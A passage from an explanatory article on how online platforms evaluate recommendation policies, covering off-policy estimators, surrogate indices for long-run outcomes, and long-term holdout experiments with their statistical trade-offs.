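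Rohde also rejects the method on principle. Once a team has recorded that users clicked on the guide in 4 of 100 showings, the old policy's probability of showing it adds no information about its appeal. Rohde argues that the common repairs mostly favour policies similar to the old one, and that researchers test them on artificial problems with few actions and very large effects. The basic formula also needs exact matches, so it can't use responses to one tent to assess another. Newer versions can use similarities between items, but Rohde considers them more cumbersome than a Bayesian model.

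Studies supporting the method have mostly shown that it works for comparing similar policies, which is easier than comparing very different ones. Konishi and colleagues found that it chose the better of two fairly similar policies more reliably than a simulated A/B test did. They also explain why this advantage disappears when the policies differ more. The variance contains the term π_B²/π_A, which becomes very large if the new policy B often shows something that the old policy A rarely did.

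Their remedy uses logs from both groups of an A/B test. It compares each policy with an imaginary one in between, and the calculation simplifies to giving every reward the weight

(π_A − π_B) / (π_A + π_B)

then adding the two groups' average weighted rewards to estimate A's advantage. In the shop, a click on the guide has a weight of −0.78 instead of 8, and no weight can ever exceed 1 in size. In simulations built on viewing data from Kuaishou, this estimator reached a 5% rate of wrong choices with 100 to 200 observations, while the ordinary comparison of averages needed 350 to 400. The simulated policies had known probabilities, and the estimator still requires a live test, so it makes tests more efficient but doesn't replace them.

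The best live evidence is probably the close match between Netflix's log-based estimates for homepage rows and its A/B tests. Those estimates rely on partly random logs, and collecting them means showing users some recommendations that the company expects to be worse. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), who used data from a large short-video platform, warn that uniform randomisation is less useful than practitioners assume when a policy has many adjustable settings. Rohde's objection is convincing for choosing among millions of items or slates, but much less so for comparing a few policies that often make the same choices.

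### Surrogates for the long run

Predicting the test metric well does not help if the metric itself is a poor one. Companies care about outcomes months away, and a surrogate index tries to predict them from the first days of a test:

S(m, x) = E[Y | M = m, X = x]

Y is the long-run outcome, such as days active over the next six months. M is a set of short-run measures, such as first-week viewing and searches, and X is background information such as the user's country. The company fits S, a prediction of Y from M and X, on people whose long-run outcome it already has. It then computes S for everyone in a new test and compares the group averages.

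The comparison gives the true long-run effect only under three strong assumptions. The short-run measures and the outcome must have no unmeasured common cause. The new policy must affect the outcome only through those measures. The relationship between the measures and the outcome must be the same in the new test as in the old data.

In an invented example, each extra hour of first-week viewing is associated with four more active days over six months. Three of those days are due to people with more free time both watching more and staying longer, so persuading someone to watch another hour adds only one day. If a new policy raises viewing by 0.1 hours, the index predicts a gain of 0.4 days when the true gain is 0.1. The index would still predict a gain of 0.4 days if the extra viewing came from clickbait that eventually drove people away, even though the true effect could then be negative.

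Participants in a 2026 industry workshop, summarised by Sigerson and colleagues, broadly agreed that such bias is to be expected when a company learns the index from ordinary user data. Researchers compared a range of observational methods with the results of a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora. Even methods with detailed statistical controls were often biased, and some gave the wrong sign. The index's confidence intervals don't reveal this bias because they cover only random error, and they are often narrower than those for the long-run metric itself.

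A biased index may still lead to good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop reported that their observational indices closely tracked long-term effects in A/B tests. That is enough for a launch decision if the index usually gets the sign of the long-term effect right. But these checks often have little statistical power, since few companies have many long tests to compare with.

Participants also agreed that a simpler option, the short-run version of the target metric, is often hard to beat. A company that wants more active days over two months can count active days over two weeks. Netflix's 95% agreement between the short-run and long-run versions overstates how well they match, but a more complex index could still improve on it only a little. Managers can also tell why such a simple measure changed.

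Using a short-term version of the outcome works less well when no natural one exists. A one-week test can't measure how many people use a service at least once a month, and a two-week test would capture few repeat holiday bookings. Participants also expected problems when short-term revenue conflicts with engagement and when a product is radically new. In these cases, an index based on other signals may be worth the effort.

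The workshop's preferred source for such an index is past experiments, because random assignment balances the groups on how much free time people have. A company can check whether changes that raised first-week viewing also raised activity months later. It needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and few companies have enough. Analysts also have to split the users in each experiment, as Netflix did when it chose its launch rule, because chance differences among the same users can affect both measures and look like a real relationship.

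Surrogates learned from experiments can also fail when teams optimise them. One workshop participant reported that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. A team could then raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would no longer predict day-60 engagement. An index learned from notification tests may also mislead in a ranking test, because the two kinds of change affect users differently. A permanent ranking change also keeps acting on users after the test ends, which breaks the assumption that all its effects pass through the first week's measures.

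### Long holdouts with more than one measure

A company can check a surrogate only by running some experiments long enough to observe the real outcome. Withholding a single change from some users for months isolates the effect of that change. A holdout that withholds many changes measures their total effect but does not show how much each one contributed.

Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or more. Such tests can detect reversals like those at Facebook and YouTube, as well as benefits that grow over time. When YouTube made its home-page recommendations more varied, the number of daily viewers rose, and the effect grew over more than four months.

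Holding users back on an old version has substantial drawbacks. Engineers have to keep that version working while the rest of the system changes, and if the new version is better, the held-out users go without it.

Keeping the group small limits those costs but reduces statistical power. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a company needs approximately

d = 2.8 × √(1/n_H + 1/n_R)

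where n_H is the number of people measured in the holdout and n_R the number in the rest of the service. Suppose a service with 10 million users holds out 1% of them. For viewing time, which it records for everybody, it can detect a difference of about 0.009 standard deviations. If only 2% of users answer a satisfaction survey, the holdout supplies 2,000 answers and the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.063. To detect 0.02, the company would have to hold out about 11% of its users or survey them repeatedly. Repeated surveys help less than the same number of answers from new people, because one person's answers resemble each other.

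These numbers matter when a company sets a limit on harm. Suppose it decides in advance that satisfaction may not fall by more than 0.05 standard deviations, and the 1% holdout suggests a fall of 0.03. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.07 to a rise of 0.01. The change is not statistically significant, but the interval includes falls larger than the limit. A company that requires proof of safety would have to collect more answers or reverse some changes, while one that acts only on significant harm would carry on.

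Adding measures, however, raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent measures and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. The company can reduce false alarms by naming a few important measures beforehand and setting stricter thresholds for the rest.

The choice of measures determines whether a holdout provides any evidence about user value. Facebook's holdout for its quality scores was mainly informative about activity, while its nine-year test without adverts and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge also included user surveys. But surveys at the end of a long test miss everyone who has left, so average satisfaction can rise if a policy drives away its least satisfied users. A company can also survey people early and report departures alongside the survey results.

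Running a holdout for a long time doesn't remove interference either. If a new ranking rule has led creators to make more sensational material, the held-out users will see some of it too, and the comparison will understate the harm.
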